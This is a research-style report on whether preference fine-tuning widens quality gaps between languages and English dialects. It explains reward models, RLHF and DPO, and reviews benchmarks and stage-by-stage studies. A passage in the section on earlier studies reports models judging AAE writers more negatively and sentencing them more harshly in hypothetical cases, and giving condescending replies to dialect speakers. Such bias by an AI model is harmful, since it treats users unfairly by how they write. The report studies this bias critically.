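# Does preference fine-tuning widen quality gaps between languages and dialects?

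## How preference fine-tuning works and how a quality gap is measured

A large language model is a computer program that generates text one small piece at a time. The models behind chat assistants go through several rounds of training before release, including preference fine-tuning, which uses judgments about which of two replies to the same request is better. This round shapes much of what users notice, such as the tone, length and layout of the assistant's answers. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that in early work a narrow group of people compared the replies, and that the data for the supervised training before that step was almost entirely English. Someone who writes to an assistant in Swahili, Indian English or African American English (AAE) may therefore gain less from preference fine-tuning than someone who writes in standard English. But they may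 gain just as much, because skills a model learns in one language can carry over to another. A gap between two groups of users can arise at any stage of training, so this section describes the stages first.

### The training stages

Developers first train a base model on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, until it is good at predicting each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The resulting model continues text and does little else. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar.

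Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the pretrained model to answer prompts rather than just continue text. Developers collect prompts with good replies and continue the same next-token training, but count only the reply tokens towards the loss, the number that training minimizes. Depending on the languages of these replies, SFT can open or close a quality gap before preference fine-tuning begins.

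For preference fine-tuning, developers generate two or more replies to each prompt, and people mark the better one. Often a judge model, a general language model instructed to compare replies, does this instead. Lambert explains that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) pushes the model towards one particular reply, token by token, while preference fine-tuning works on whole replies and also gives examples of what to avoid. The main methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO).

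Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not use preference judgments. A program checks whether a mathematics answer is right, or whether a reply has the three paragraphs the user asked for, and the model earns a reward if the check succeeds. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, notes that this removes both the reward model of RLHF and the pairwise loss of DPO. RLVR is a useful comparison because if a gap also widens under it, preference judgments cannot be the whole cause.

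Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name RLVR in *Tülu 3*. They trained their model with SFT on about 940,000 prompts, then DPO on roughly 354,000 preference pairs, then RLVR. They released a version of the model from each stage, so anyone can give all the versions the same test and see where a gap changes. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, tried to separate the effects of the base model, SFT and preference fine-tuning, but could not for Llama 2 Chat because Meta had not released its SFT version.

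According to Lambert, training recipes vary widely in 2026, and some developers train separate specialist models and then merge their skills into one. Developers still use preference judgments for requests whose answers a program cannot check. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, handles such requests with reinforcement learning against a reward model that another team had already published. Reusing a reward model saves money, but it can also spread that model's weakness in a language to many chat models.

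### The reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number. Developers usually build it from the SFT model by adding a final layer that produces the score. To fit the scores to recorded judgments they need an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\Pr(\text{judge prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}} = \sigma(s_1 - s_2), \qquad s_1 = r(x,y_1),\; s_2 = r(x,y_2)$$

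Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two replies, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of reply $y$ to prompt $x$, with $s_1 = r(x,y_1)$ and $s_2 = r(x,y_2)$. The left side is the probability that a judge prefers the first reply. The constant $e$ is about 2.718, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if the first reply scores one point higher and 95% if it scores three points higher.

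Training then minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all recorded pairs, where $y_w$ is the reply the judge preferred and $y_l$ the one the judge rejected. The loss is small when the preferred reply has a clear lead and large when the order is wrong. Because it is an average, a language with one pair in a hundred contributes about a hundredth of it. A reward model can thus look good overall while ordering replies in that language hardly better than chance. Researchers check for this with pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred reply gets the higher score. Guessing would give 50%.

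The formula contains only differences between the scores of replies to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that, as a result, adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to every score changes neither the predicted preferences nor the chat model that ideal training would produce. Suppose a reward model scores every reply to an AAE prompt two points lower than the same reply to a standard English version of the prompt. In theory this is harmless, because all replies to the AAE prompt lose the same two points. The deduction does harm if two candidate replies to one prompt differ in dialect and only the AAE reply loses the points. A test that compares only average scores between dialects cannot distinguish these cases.

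### The RLHF objective

Once the reward model is ready, developers train the chat model to score well on it, with a penalty for drifting from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The chat model in training is $\pi$, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it produces reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The starting model, normally the SFT model, is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over prompts from a set $D$ and over replies that the chat model generates. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two models give identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized, so a large $\beta$ keeps the chat model close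 to the starting model. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because without a penalty the chat model can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

This problem has an exact solution on paper, which Rafailov and colleagues make the starting point of their own method:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

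Here $\exp(z)$ means $e^z$, and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. So ideal RLHF takes the replies the starting model could already produce and reweights them by their scores.

A hypothetical example shows how this can widen the gap between languages. Suppose every prompt has one good reply and one bad one, the good reply's reward is two points higher in both English and Swahili, and $\beta$ is 1. Training then multiplies the odds of the good reply by $e^2$, about 7.4, in both languages. If the starting model gives the good English reply 10% of the time, it ends at 45%. If it gives the good Swahili reply 0.1% of the time, it ends at 0.7%. The gap grows from about 10 percentage points to about 44, even though the reward difference is the same in both languages.

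Real training only approximates the solution, by sampling replies and making the high-scoring ones more likely. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several replies to one prompt and compares each score with the group's average. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in RLVR, if every reply in the group is wrong, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that prompt. In groups of eight, a model that solves a problem half the time will almost always have at least one correct reply to learn from, while a model that solves it 1% of the time will have one in about 8% of groups. This puts languages in which the model starts out weak at a further disadvantage.

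### Direct preference optimization

DPO skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turn the exact solution around so that the reward stands alone:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is very hard to compute, but it is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is a loss on the chat model itself:

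$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \text{average over } D \text{ of } -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $D$ is the set of recorded pairs and $\pi_\theta$ is the chat model with parameters $\theta$. The ratio $\rho(y)$ is the chat model's probability of giving reply $y$ divided by the starting model's, and $\beta \log \rho(y)$ is the implicit reward. It is positive if training has made the reply more likely and negative if less likely. The loss falls as the preferred reply's implicit reward rises relative to the rejected one's, and pairs in which the rejected reply has the higher implicit reward influence each update most. Researchers can also compute the implicit reward on test pairs to measure a DPO model's pairwise accuracy, as they would for a reward model.

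DPO and RLHF can produce different models, even though DPO is derived from the RLHF objective. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain why in a tutorial, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, not from new replies that the model generates during training. In their example, there are three possible replies. The starting model gives the first two with equal probability and never gives the third, and the only recorded judgment prefers the first to the second. RLHF produces a model that gives the first reply. The DPO loss reaches its minimum as soon as the probability of the second reply falls to zero, even if most of the probability has moved to the third, which nobody judged. Similarly, if a language is missing from the pairs, the DPO loss doesn't directly determine what happens to replies in that language. An RLHF reward model does score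 those replies, accurately or not, provided that the developers include prompts in the language.

### Varieties, and what "quality" means

A dialect is a variety of a language tied to a region or social group, with its own grammar, vocabulary or spelling. In AAE, "she be working" means that she works regularly, a meaning "she is working" does not have in Standard American English (SAE). Linguists have no purely linguistic test for distinguishing a dialect from a separate language, and the usual labels depend a good deal on politics and history. Register, by contrast, is the way one speaker adapts language to a situation, so the same person writes "could you kindly confirm" to a bank and "u sure?" to a friend.

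Ryan and colleagues treat languages and English dialects as separate axes, which makes sense because a model can fail at them for different reasons. It may have little text to learn from in a low-resource language, whereas it may follow a request in an English dialect well enough but reply in a way that doesn't suit the user. Dialect is also easily confused with register in social media data, where AAE examples are often informal. If replies to these examples are worse than replies to formal SAE, either dialect or register could be the cause, so informal SAE would be the better reference.

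"Quality" also covers three separate things. A reply can solve the user's task, which researchers test with questions that have known answers. It can be fluent, meaning that a competent speaker would find the grammar and wording natural, which they measure with speakers' ratings or a judge model. And it can be in the variety the user wants. A reply can easily succeed at one of these and fail at another. A correct, well-written English answer to a question in Yoruba solves the task for a bilingual reader but is useless to someone who reads only Yoruba. A program that checks only the final number gives full marks to a solution that switches language halfway through. Users also don't always want a reply in the variety they wrote in. Some AAE speakers may welcome an assistant's AAE, while others may find it mocking or prefer SAE for a work email. Researchers have to ask users which variety they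 want, because a multiple-choice test doesn't measure that.

### When a gap widens

Take some measure of quality on a scale from 0 to 100. The quality gap is the score for the reference variety, usually standard English, minus the score for the other variety. A training stage widens the gap if the reference variety gains more from it:

$$\text{widening} = (R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{before}}) - (V_{\text{after}} - V_{\text{before}})$$

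$R$ is the score for the reference variety and $V$ is the score for the other variety. A positive result means the gap widened, and a negative result means it narrowed. The gap can widen even when both scores improve.

Suppose that before preference fine-tuning a model solves 60% of tasks in standard English and 30% in another variety, and that afterwards it solves 80% and 45%. The gains are 20 and 15 points, so the gap has widened by 5. Other ways of comparing the same four numbers give other answers:

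| Measure | Before | After | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in points | 30 | 35 | wider |
| Success rate, reference ÷ other | 2.00 | 1.78 | narrower |
| Failure rate, other ÷ reference | 1.75 | 2.75 | wider |

A developer could truthfully report that the other variety's score rose by half while standard English's rose by a third. A critic could use the same results to report, just as truthfully, that failures halved for standard English users and fell by about a fifth for the others. Readers need to know the measure to interpret either claim. Ryan and colleagues state disparities in percentage points, which show how many more requests out of every hundred fail for one group than for the other.

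Differences in points can mislead near the ends of a scale. If the reference variety scores 95 out of 100, it can gain only 5 points, so almost any progress in the other variety will narrow the gap. At the bottom of the scale, a base model's scores can hide a difference between varieties. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that a base model's output is not a real attempt at a correct answer, because the model was trained to produce plausible text. A textbook may print a wrong answer to explain the mistake, and a base model that continues a question in the same way is doing what it was trained to do. Two varieties can therefore both score close to zero even when the base model has far more usable knowledge in one of them. When SFT teaches the model to answer, the difference appears in the scores, and it looks as though SFT created it.

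To isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning, a study has to use the SFT model it started from as the baseline. Comparing the base model with the finished chat model measures the combined effect of every stage in between.

The widening is calculated from four measured scores, so it combines the sampling error of all four. If each of the four percentages in the example comes from a separate set of 500 test tasks, the standard error of the widening is about 4 points, and a measured widening of 5 points could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 tasks per percentage, the standard error falls to 1.3 points. Testing the model on the same tasks before and after training usually reduces the error too.

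### Three possible sources

If preference fine-tuning does widen gaps, the cause may be the reward model, the base model or the judges, and each produces somewhat different evidence.

If the reward model is at fault, it has learned the recorded preferences well for standard English but badly for other varieties. Its pairwise accuracy should then be lowest for the varieties where the quality gap widens most. The gap should widen during the preference stage but little during SFT, and it should widen more as developers lower $\beta$, which lets the chat model optimize the reward further. Adding preference pairs in the neglected variety should reduce the widening. RLVR, which has no learned reward model, should not produce the same pattern. Under DPO, the same predictions apply to the implicit reward.

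If the base model causes the gap, the gap exists before anyone collects preferences. It should follow the amount of text available in each language and persist or grow under SFT and RLVR as well as under preference fine-tuning. A better reward model would change little. The Swahili example is a case of this. It shows that perfectly fair rewards can widen a gap the base model already had, so a sharp increase in the gap during preference fine-tuning doesn't prove that the reward model is faulty.

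Judges' errors are the hardest to detect. Annotators may mark down a dialect they find unprofessional, or accept clumsy text in a language they read poorly, and a judge model may do either. A reward model that reproduces their judgments will have high pairwise accuracy on their labels, so the problem shows only when speakers of the variety judge the same pairs and disagree. Collecting more labels would help only if they came from different judges. A final evaluation by a judge model with the same biases could miss the gap entirely.

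Pooling judges' preferences can produce a contradictory ranking even if each judge is consistent. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which three people each rank three replies consistently, but two of the three prefer the first reply to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle, so a Bradley–Terry reward model has to misrepresent somebody's preferences. If speakers of a dialect are a small part of the pool and their preferences differ from the rest, theirs are likely to be the ones it misrepresents.

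The explanations also overlap. Developers build reward models out of language models, so a language with little pretraining text can end up with both a weak chat model and a weak reward model. The reward model's low pairwise accuracy in that language is then partly a base-model problem. The cleanest way to separate the explanations is to hold the base model and SFT fixed, change only the preference data, the reward model or the judges, and see whether the gap changes.

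## Tests of deployed models: how large the gaps are now

On multiple-choice knowledge tests, the strongest models now score nearly as well on average in other languages as in English. On reasoning problems, all eight models in a 2026 test scored lower in AAE than in SAE, by 1.5 to 5.7 points out of 100. However, an average over 42 languages can hide very poor performance in one of them, and a test that checks only the final answer doesn't measure how well a reply reads.

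### Knowledge tests in many languages

Developers mostly use Global-MMLU, a 42-language version of an English test called MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. The languages range from French and German to Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model averages 94.0% over the 42 languages, compared with 92.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 89.0% for Claude Sonnet 5. If Fable 5.1 answered every English question correctly, the other 41 languages would average 93.9%, so the average gap between English and the others is at most about 6 points. If its English score is nearer 95%, the gap is about 1 point.

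The weakest language could still be far behind, because a model that scored 95% in 41 languages and 53% in the last one would also average 94.0%. Anthropic warns in the same document that "output quality varies by language". It also reports 93.0% for Fable 5.1 on MILU, a test of culturally specific knowledge in English and ten Indian languages. By the same arithmetic, the ten Indian languages average at least 92.3%. The MILU average puts a stricter limit on how far behind one language could be than the Global-MMLU average does, because one very low score lowers an average of 11 languages more than an average of 42.

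Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page gives Claude Fable 5.2's Global-MMLU score in each language as a percentage of its English score. This format makes gaps look small when the English score is high. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly in English, and another language is listed at 95% of that. The model then answers about 90% correctly in that language, and gets nearly twice as many wrong as in English.

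The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests models from several developers on the same questions. In early December 2026, the leaders in Artificial Analysis' *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark Compare Leading LLMs by Language* were models that their developers have since succeeded. These are the rounded scores of two of them:

| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | French | Hindi | All languages |
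|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95 | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 | 93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95 | 94 | 94 | 93 | 92 | 92 |

The site lists 16 languages, and the table omits eleven of them, including Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese. If the last column is a plain average of all 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro averages about 92 in those eleven.

Gaps were much larger a few years ago. In its system card for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, OpenAI compared two of its cheaper models on a test with roughly 500 questions per language:

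| Language | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | Gap to English, older model | Gap to English, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80.3 | 93.9 | – | – |
| Amharic | 6.1 | 42.7 | 74.2 | 51.2 |
| Hausa | 26.1 | 58.5 | 54.2 | 35.4 |
| Northern Sotho | 26.9 | 37.4 | 53.4 | 56.5 |

The newer model was better in all four languages, and the gap narrowed a lot for Amharic and Hausa. For Northern Sotho the gap grew by 3 points, but given the number of questions, the standard error of that change is about 3.5 points, so it may not have grown at all. Progress in English did not carry over equally to every African language. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, May 2025) still described a large gap in both capability and safety between a small group of globally dominant languages and the rest.

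### How far to trust the small gaps

The recent figures from these tests are hard to interpret, partly because the best models already score about 95% in English, so only harder tests can show further progress there.

Translation can also distort scores. Professional translators, volunteers and Google Translate all contributed to Global-MMLU, so the quality of the questions differs between languages. According to *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026), machine-translated tests miss cultural and linguistic nuances, and their results correlate poorly with human judgments. A garbled question lowers the score of a model that knows the language well. Translation can also raise a score, because a translated question keeps its original subject matter, often American, which the model may have learned about in English. A good score on such questions doesn't mean that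 the model can answer what people in Lagos or Addis Ababa ask. Tests written in the language from the start avoid this problem. INCLUDE takes its questions from regional school and professional exams in 44 languages. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, averaged 90.5% on INCLUDE and 93.2% on Global-MMLU. The questions differ, so the 2.7-point difference is not a language gap, but it suggests that the translated test may somewhat overstate the model's ability.

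Multiple-choice tests don't measure fluency. TrainAI's press release *Frontier AI models score worse than a coin flip on grammar* (2026) reports that leading models did worse than chance in some of the 30 languages in a grammar test designed by linguists. TrainAI markets the test to businesses choosing a model, so this is weaker evidence than a research paper with published methods. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) attributes poorer accuracy in the languages of low- and middle-income countries to their small share of online text. If so, the gap starts in the base model, and preference fine-tuning might worsen or repair it.

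### ReDial: the same problems in two dialects

Dialect gaps are easier to measure in one respect, since researchers can write the same problem in two versions of one language. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReDial, a test built this way. The researchers took more than 1,200 problems from seven existing English tests, covering algorithms, logic, mathematics and planning. They hired AAE speakers to rewrite each problem in their dialect and checked the rewrites. Both versions have the same correct answer, so a model that understands both equally well should score the same on both.

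In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) reran the test on newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three families of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Yang rebuilt the test set from the original sources, corrected mistakes, removed duplicates and turned the problems into multiple-choice questions, leaving 1,200 pairs. Each model answered once with written reasoning and once without. The table gives the SAE score minus the AAE score, in percentage points, for answers with reasoning. A negative number means the model did better in AAE.

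| Model | Algorithms | Logic | Mathematics | Planning | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Mini | 2.6 | 7.2 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.2 | −0.9 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 6.7 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 11.1 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.1 | −0.3 | 11.3 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 1.6 | 6.1 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 4.4 |
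| Qwen 3 8B | 2.6 | 5.5 | 3.6 | −5.8 | 1.5 |

(Yang's results label the larger Qwen model 27B, but the model identifier in the appendix is for the 32B version.)

The gap averages between 3 and 4 points across the eight models on each task, so no single task accounts for it. Larger models don't reliably have smaller gaps. The larger model has a smaller gap in the Llama and Gemma families but a bigger one in the Qwen family. Some of the small planning gaps tell us very little, because the model failed at planning in both dialects. Gemma 3 12B, for example, solved 3.1% of the planning problems in SAE and 2.2% in AAE. Yang made this task harder by requiring the answer in seconds.

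Individual cells are noisy because each is based on only 225 to 362 problems. The averages have a standard error of 1.1 to 1.7 points if the two versions are treated as separate samples, and pairing should reduce it. The smallest average gaps, for Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 27B, could therefore be chance. But all eight models also scored lower on average in AAE when they answered without reasoning, by 2.1 to 5.2 points. Sixteen results in the same direction are hard to attribute to chance, even though they all come from the same set of problems.

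Written reasoning greatly improves accuracy in both dialects but leaves most of the gap between them. With reasoning, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 63.3% to 91.1% in SAE and from 59.6% to 88.0% in AAE, which narrowed the gap slightly, from 3.7 to 3.1 percentage points. But the relative gap in failures widened. GPT-5.5 failed on AAE problems 1.1 times as often as on SAE problems without reasoning, and 1.35 times as often with it (about 12 failures per 100 problems, compared with 9).

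### Is it the dialect?

Yang found that rewriting SAE problems in AAE lowered the accuracy of nine smaller models by 3.1 points on average, whereas damaging the text or machine-translating it into other languages lowered accuracy by 1.2 points at most. The damage included dropping 15% of the characters, replacing 5% with random ones and capitalizing every other letter. The comparison with damaged text is strong evidence that models don't just do worse on any unusual-looking text. The translation result is more puzzling, since models usually lose much more than that in low-resource languages, and it would be unwise to conclude from it that AAE is harder for models than Yoruba.

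Other explanations are possible. A rewrite may leave out a detail or make a condition ambiguous, which would make the AAE problem harder. Yang found that a separate model for measuring similarity of meaning rated AAE and SAE versions of the same text as very similar, but did this check on tweets and automatically generated dialect, not on the ReDial problems. Register may also contribute, because the original problems are in fairly formal, academic English, and a speaker who rewrites one in AAE may also make it more casual. Yang also cleaned up the spelling and grammar of some source problems. If this helped the SAE versions more than the AAE versions, part of the gap comes from the editing.

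The gap still matters to users, who write in dialect and register together. But the 3-point figure estimates the effect of writing a problem the way these AAE speakers wrote it, and the effect of the grammar and vocabulary alone may be smaller. GPT-5.5 is also no longer OpenAI's newest model, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out in September.

### Earlier studies of replies and stereotypes

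ReDial measures whether answers are correct, while *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) measures what speakers think of the replies. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 messages from native speakers of standard American English, standard British English and eight other varieties, including AAE and Indian, Nigerian, Jamaican and Singaporean English. The models mostly answered in a standard variety. Native speakers rated the replies to the other eight varieties as more stereotyping, demeaning and condescending, and as showing a poorer understanding of the message. When the researchers told the models to imitate the user's variety, speakers rated GPT-4's replies as warmer and as showing better understanding than GPT-3.5's, but also as more stereotyping. Both models are now old, so the study is better evidence about what to measure than about today's assistants.

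*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) tested how models judge writers by their dialect. The researchers adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners hear the same content in two accents and judge the speakers. They gave models texts in AAE or SAE, without mentioning race, and asked them to describe the writer or make a decision about them. The models associated AAE writers with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs, and were more likely to convict them and sentence them to death in hypothetical criminal cases. When asked directly about Black people, models trained on human feedback produced fewer negative stereotypes than models without that training, but the covert stereotypes triggered by dialect alone remained.

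This is the first result here that bears on preference fine-tuning itself. Plausibly, annotators penalized openly racist replies, which are easy to recognize, but had no reason to compare how a model treats two people who write differently. A single reply that recommends a modest job looks harmless, and the bias appears only across many such comparisons. But the models Hofmann and colleagues compared differed in more than human feedback, and a model can stereotype a writer without giving a worse answer to the writer's question.

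### The limit of testing finished models

GPT-5.5's 3-point gap on ReDial could have arisen in several ways. The base model may already have had a 3-point gap that post-training left unchanged. It may instead have had a 10-point gap that post-training mostly closed, or no gap at all, in which case post-training created it. Each case would call for a different remedy, but the finished model's scores would be the same in all three.

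Comparing model generations doesn't show which stage of training changes the gaps. OpenAI could have changed the pretraining text, the example replies and the preference data between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, so the narrower gap for Amharic could come from any of them. Yang also examined tokenizers, training updates and reward models, and found differences between the dialects in each. But Yang trained no models, and acknowledges that the experiments therefore cannot identify when in training the gaps arise. To identify this, researchers need versions of the same model from before and after each stage.

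## Released models compared before and after each training stage

In the main study to test released models before and after each training stage, the gap between US English and two other Englishes opened mostly during SFT, and preference fine-tuning changed it little. But the base models scored so low on the dialect test that it may have missed a gap that already existed. Training on largely English data improved performance in most other languages.

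### Four chat models and where they came from

Ryan and colleagues tested nine models of about seven billion parameters each. Two were base models (Llama 2 and Mistral v0.1), four were chat models built on them, and three were the SFT versions that the developers had released.

| Chat model | Base model | SFT version | Preference method | Who judged the replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | Llama 2 | not released | RLHF | people |
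| Tülu 2 DPO | Llama 2 | Tülu 2 | DPO | GPT-4 |
| Zephyr | Mistral | Mistral SFT | DPO | GPT-4 |
| Starling | Mistral | OpenChat 3.5 | reinforcement learning with a reward model | GPT-4 |

For three of the four, the preferences came from OpenAI's GPT-4 acting as a judge, so the results are weak evidence about human annotators. All nine models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones, so later replications are important.

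### A word-guessing game in three Englishes

The dialect test uses recordings of a party game from *MD3* (Eisenstein, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023). One player had to get a partner to say a secret word without using that word or any of five forbidden ones. The players were Telugu speakers recruited in Hyderabad, Yoruba speakers educated in English in Nigeria, and Americans born in the western United States. In one Nigerian game, the answer was "science fiction". The describer prompted "science" by asking which classes a pupil can join in "ss1", a year of Nigerian secondary school, and "fiction" by asking what to call a movie that isn't real.

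Ryan and colleagues kept the games the players had won, cut each transcript just before the right guess, and asked the models for the secret word. An answer counted as correct if it contained that word and no forbidden words.

Llama 2 got about 5% right and Mistral about 8%, and accuracy differed by only about 1 point between the dialects. After training, the gap reached as much as 17.1 points. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy rose from Mistral to each of its two SFT versions.

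| SFT version | US English | Nigerian English | Indian English | Widening, US–Nigerian | Widening, US–Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | 29.3 | 20.3 | 15.2 | 9.0 | 14.1 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 36.3 | 27.9 | 20.3 | 8.4 | 16.0 |

SFT widened OpenChat's gap by 16.0 points, from about 1 to about 17, so SFT alone can produce nearly the largest gap in the study. Mistral SFT ended near 37% in US English and 23% in Indian English, a wider gap than before whether measured in points, by the ratio of success rates or by the ratio of failure rates.

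Preference fine-tuning had much smaller effects. Between Mistral SFT and Zephyr, only US English improved significantly. Between OpenChat and Starling, no dialect changed significantly, though Nigerian English fell the most. This is weak evidence of further widening, because a significant gain in one dialect and insignificant gains in two others don't show that the gains differ. The word-guessing game is also a poor test of what preference fine-tuning mainly teaches, because Zephyr's explanations could become clearer or more polite for Americans than for Nigerians without changing its score.

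The players differed in more than dialect. All pairs drew from the same word list, but Eisenstein and colleagues report that some words were clearly harder for players outside the United States, probably because the list leaned towards Western celebrities and landmarks. American pairs solved 83.7% of the word games, Indian pairs 77.5% and Nigerian pairs 67.8%. Dropping the failed games removes the impossible ones, but a model still needs some knowledge of Nigerian schools to use a hint about ss1.

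Comparing the same games before and after training doesn't remove the effect of this difference in difficulty. A model that can't play at all fails easy and hard games alike, and once it learns to play, it gains more on the easy ones. But difficulty for people doesn't explain the whole pattern, since the Mistral models gained least in Indian English even though Indian pairs did better than Nigerian pairs.

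### Nine languages

To compare languages, Ryan and colleagues used two tests in Arabic, Bengali, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Russian, Swahili and Telugu. Belebele has 900 multiple-choice reading questions in each language, all about the same passages. In TyDiQA, the model must copy the answer to a question from a paragraph.

On Belebele, training significantly improved performance in most languages and did not significantly reduce it in any. On TyDiQA, Tülu and Starling improved in most languages, while Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine. Bengali performance on TyDiQA fell in all four chat models, by 12.7% in Llama 2 Chat, 9.7% in Zephyr, 8.2% in Tülu and 0.8% in Starling.

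Tülu improved in all nine languages on Belebele, but it gained most in English, so the others fell further behind in points.

Ryan and colleagues attribute the difference between Tülu and Zephyr to the languages in their SFT data. Tülu's developers wanted an English assistant, but 13.1% of their data was in other languages, compared with 0.1% of UltraChat, which was used to train Zephyr. Most of Tülu's non-English text came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Only 71 of Tülu's roughly 1.3 million examples were in Bengali, and UltraChat had none.

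This explanation is plausible, and the timing supports it, since the losses on TyDiQA were already present in Mistral SFT, before the preference stage that produced Zephyr. Starling also fits the explanation. It shares Zephyr's base model, but its SFT data overlaps with Tülu's, and it improved in most languages, as Tülu did. The Bengali results fit less well. With the same 71 examples, Tülu got better at Bengali multiple-choice questions but worse at copying Bengali answers out of a paragraph, so the amount of data in a language can't be the only factor.

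### Opinions about countries

The study's third part covers opinions, which show how a reward model's preferences carry over to a chat model but don't measure quality. Ryan and colleagues first compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Llama 2's answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerian than to American opinion, while Llama 2 Chat's were 3.5 points closer to American opinion.

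They then tested the reward model used to train Starling on 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, filling in each of 181 countries as the answer. The reward model ranked the United States above every country except Morocco. For countries in a 2023 Gallup poll of Americans, its ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the respondents' ranking, where 1 would mean the same order.

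Starling, the chat model trained on those rewards, ranked the countries much as the other Mistral models did, and its ranking had little in common with the reward model's. Ryan and colleagues based this ranking on the probability Starling assigned to the same sentences. They suggest that preference fine-tuning did not include questions like these. That would fit the RLHF objective, which averages rewards only over the training prompts. The probability of a sentence also depends on how often a country's name appears in text, which could mask a modest shift in preference.

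Bias in a reward model therefore doesn't prove that the chat model has the same bias. A reward model that misjudges African American English (AAE) may do little harm if the training prompts contain no AAE, but it may do more once developers add some.

### Did SFT create the dialect gap or reveal it?

The base models' near-zero scores on the word game may hide a gap. The prompt described the rules but gave no worked example, and the models had ten tokens to answer.

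Write a model's score in a dialect as

$$s = f \times k$$

where $f$ is the share of games in which it makes a proper guess and $k$ is the share of those guesses that are right. The gap between US and Indian English is then $f\,(k_{\text{US}} - k_{\text{Indian}})$, provided $f$ is the same for both. If SFT raises $f$ from 20% to 95% and leaves $k$ unchanged, the gap grows almost fivefold, although the model understands neither dialect any better or worse than before.

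Ryan and colleagues' figures allow a rough check. Mistral SFT reached about 37% in US English and 23% in Indian English. If SFT had raised only $f$, the base model's 8% in US English would imply about 5% in Indian English, a gap of 3 points. The measured gap was about 1 point. But MD3 contains only 1,629 American and 1,103 Indian games, and some involve guessing images rather than words. If half were usable, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.5 points, so a true gap of 3 points could easily have been measured as 1.

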